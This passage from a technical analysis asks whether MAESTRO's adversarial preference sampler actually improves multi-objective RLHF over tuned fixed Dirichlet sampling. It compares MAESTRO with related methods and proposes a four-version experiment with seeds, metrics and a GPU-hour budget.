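Separate reference models also help to interpret a collapsed front. On TL;DR with the second summary reward, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses across preference weights. This alone would suggest that training had failed, but the MORLHF models' responses were almost as similar to one another. When the front is this short, even a model that ignores its weights has a small shortfall.

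### What the adversary contributed

Most comparisons in the MAESTRO paper change several things at once:

| MAESTRO compared with | What else differs besides the training preferences |
|---|---|
| MORLHF | the number of models |
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | parameter averaging instead of one conditioned policy |
| RiC | supervised fine-tuning toward target scores |
| Panacea | weights built into the network, a longer training run |
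| Fixed Dirichlet distributions | nothing by design |

Only the last comparison, which Lee and colleagues ran on HH-RLHF, isolates the adversary's effect. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered about the same range as the centred setting, (5, 5), with a modestly better trade-off. On humor and helpfulness, its advantage was much larger, and it reached regions that none of the three fixed settings covered.

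This evidence supports the adversary, but it is limited. The results appear as fronts, without lowest returns, shortfalls or the number of seeds, and the search covered only three settings. MAESTRO's lead of 0.353 in lowest return on BeaverTails does not measure the adversary's effect, because that table has no fixed-Dirichlet version of the same model.

Other parts of the design also affect coverage. Removing the written description of each objective from the prompt reduced MAESTRO's coverage at extreme preferences, and a model trained with fixed sampling could use the same description.

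The method uses little compute because it trains one model once. A fixed sampler would save just as much, so the adversary does not explain the saving either.

MO-ODPO collapsed in Lee and colleagues' implementation, but this is weak evidence about fixed sampling because they attribute the collapse to their own setting. Their front stayed collapsed through four epochs, whereas Gupta and colleagues, using PaLM 2 XS, had seen a front that was narrow after one epoch but widened considerably with further training.

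Gupta and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a prompt-conditioned policy, with preference weights drawn from a fixed Dirichlet distribution. This method, which resembles MAESTRO more closely, was less steerable than MO-ODPO but came closest to MO-ODPO in the judge's comparisons. On that base model, a tuned fixed distribution gave competitive results without an adversary.

### A test that would settle the question

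As of the end of November 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of MAESTRO and no test of it on a larger model. Karouzos and Aletras did the closest large-scale work, training four models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not include MAESTRO or any other adversarial sampler.

The ranking of methods can depend on the base model, which is a reason to test several. On both tasks that used all four models, LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on the three Qwen models, but the adapter-routing method beat it on Olmo 3 7B. A ranking found only on LLaMA-2-7B might also change on another model.

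A decisive test would train the same conditioned model in four ways:

1. **Tuned fixed sampling:** a Dirichlet distribution chosen from five settings on validation prompts, including at least one that favours a single objective.
2. **Return-based adversary:** MAESTRO's update with min–max normalized rewards as the payoff.
3. **Shortfall-based adversary:** the same update and rewards, but with an estimate of V\*(w) subtracted from each payoff.
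4. **Replayed sampling:** the α values recorded from the return-based adversary, applied to a new model with the adversary switched off.

Every version should use the same base model, prompt format, reward models and KL settings, and the same total number of generated responses. The fixed and replayed versions can use the adversary's 8 responses per iteration for extra policy training. Each adversary should get five trial runs for tuning its step size, to match the five settings tried for the fixed distribution.

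Humor and helpfulness on HH-RLHF would be an especially informative pair of objectives to test because it showed the largest differences between samplers. Harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails would be too, because the two objectives conflict strongly and the harmlessness reward is more reliable.

The developer should log α at every iteration, along with the weights each policy update actually uses, which can differ from the requested weights if the method relabels its data. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that falls early in an episode. Relabelling then replaces every preference requested during that episode with the narrow trade-off the robot achieved.

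The estimate of V\*(w) would be the best return at each w among eleven separately trained models. For the final evaluation, the estimate should also consider the returns of the four conditioned versions, in case one of them beats the eleven models.

With five final seeds for each version, the test needs 35 runs of the conditioned model. At about 9 GPU hours each, these runs would take 315 GPU hours, and the reference models would add 102. The total for one objective pair on BeaverTails is about 417 GPU hours, roughly four times as many as MORLHF uses. A run of the same length on HH-RLHF would use about a fifth of that dataset's prompts.

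If results vary between seeds as much as MAESTRO's lowest returns did on BeaverTails, five seeds per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.07. The main result should be the shortfall at every grid point, with its uncertainty, because a single maximum would not show where the samplers differ. The span and rank correlation of each objective would show whether the model responds to the preference weights, and held-out reward models would show whether the gains depend on the training rewards.

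The possible outcomes lead to different choices:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Tuned fixed sampling matches the return-based adversary | The adversary may save some tuning but does not produce a better model |
| The adversary beats fixed sampling, and replayed sampling matches the adversary | Changing the distribution during training helps, but a preset schedule is enough |
| The adversary beats both fixed and replayed sampling | Responding to the current model helps |
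| The shortfall-based adversary leaves smaller shortfalls than the return-based one | Estimating V\*(w) improves the choice of preferences, and the developer can weigh the gain against the cost of the reference models |
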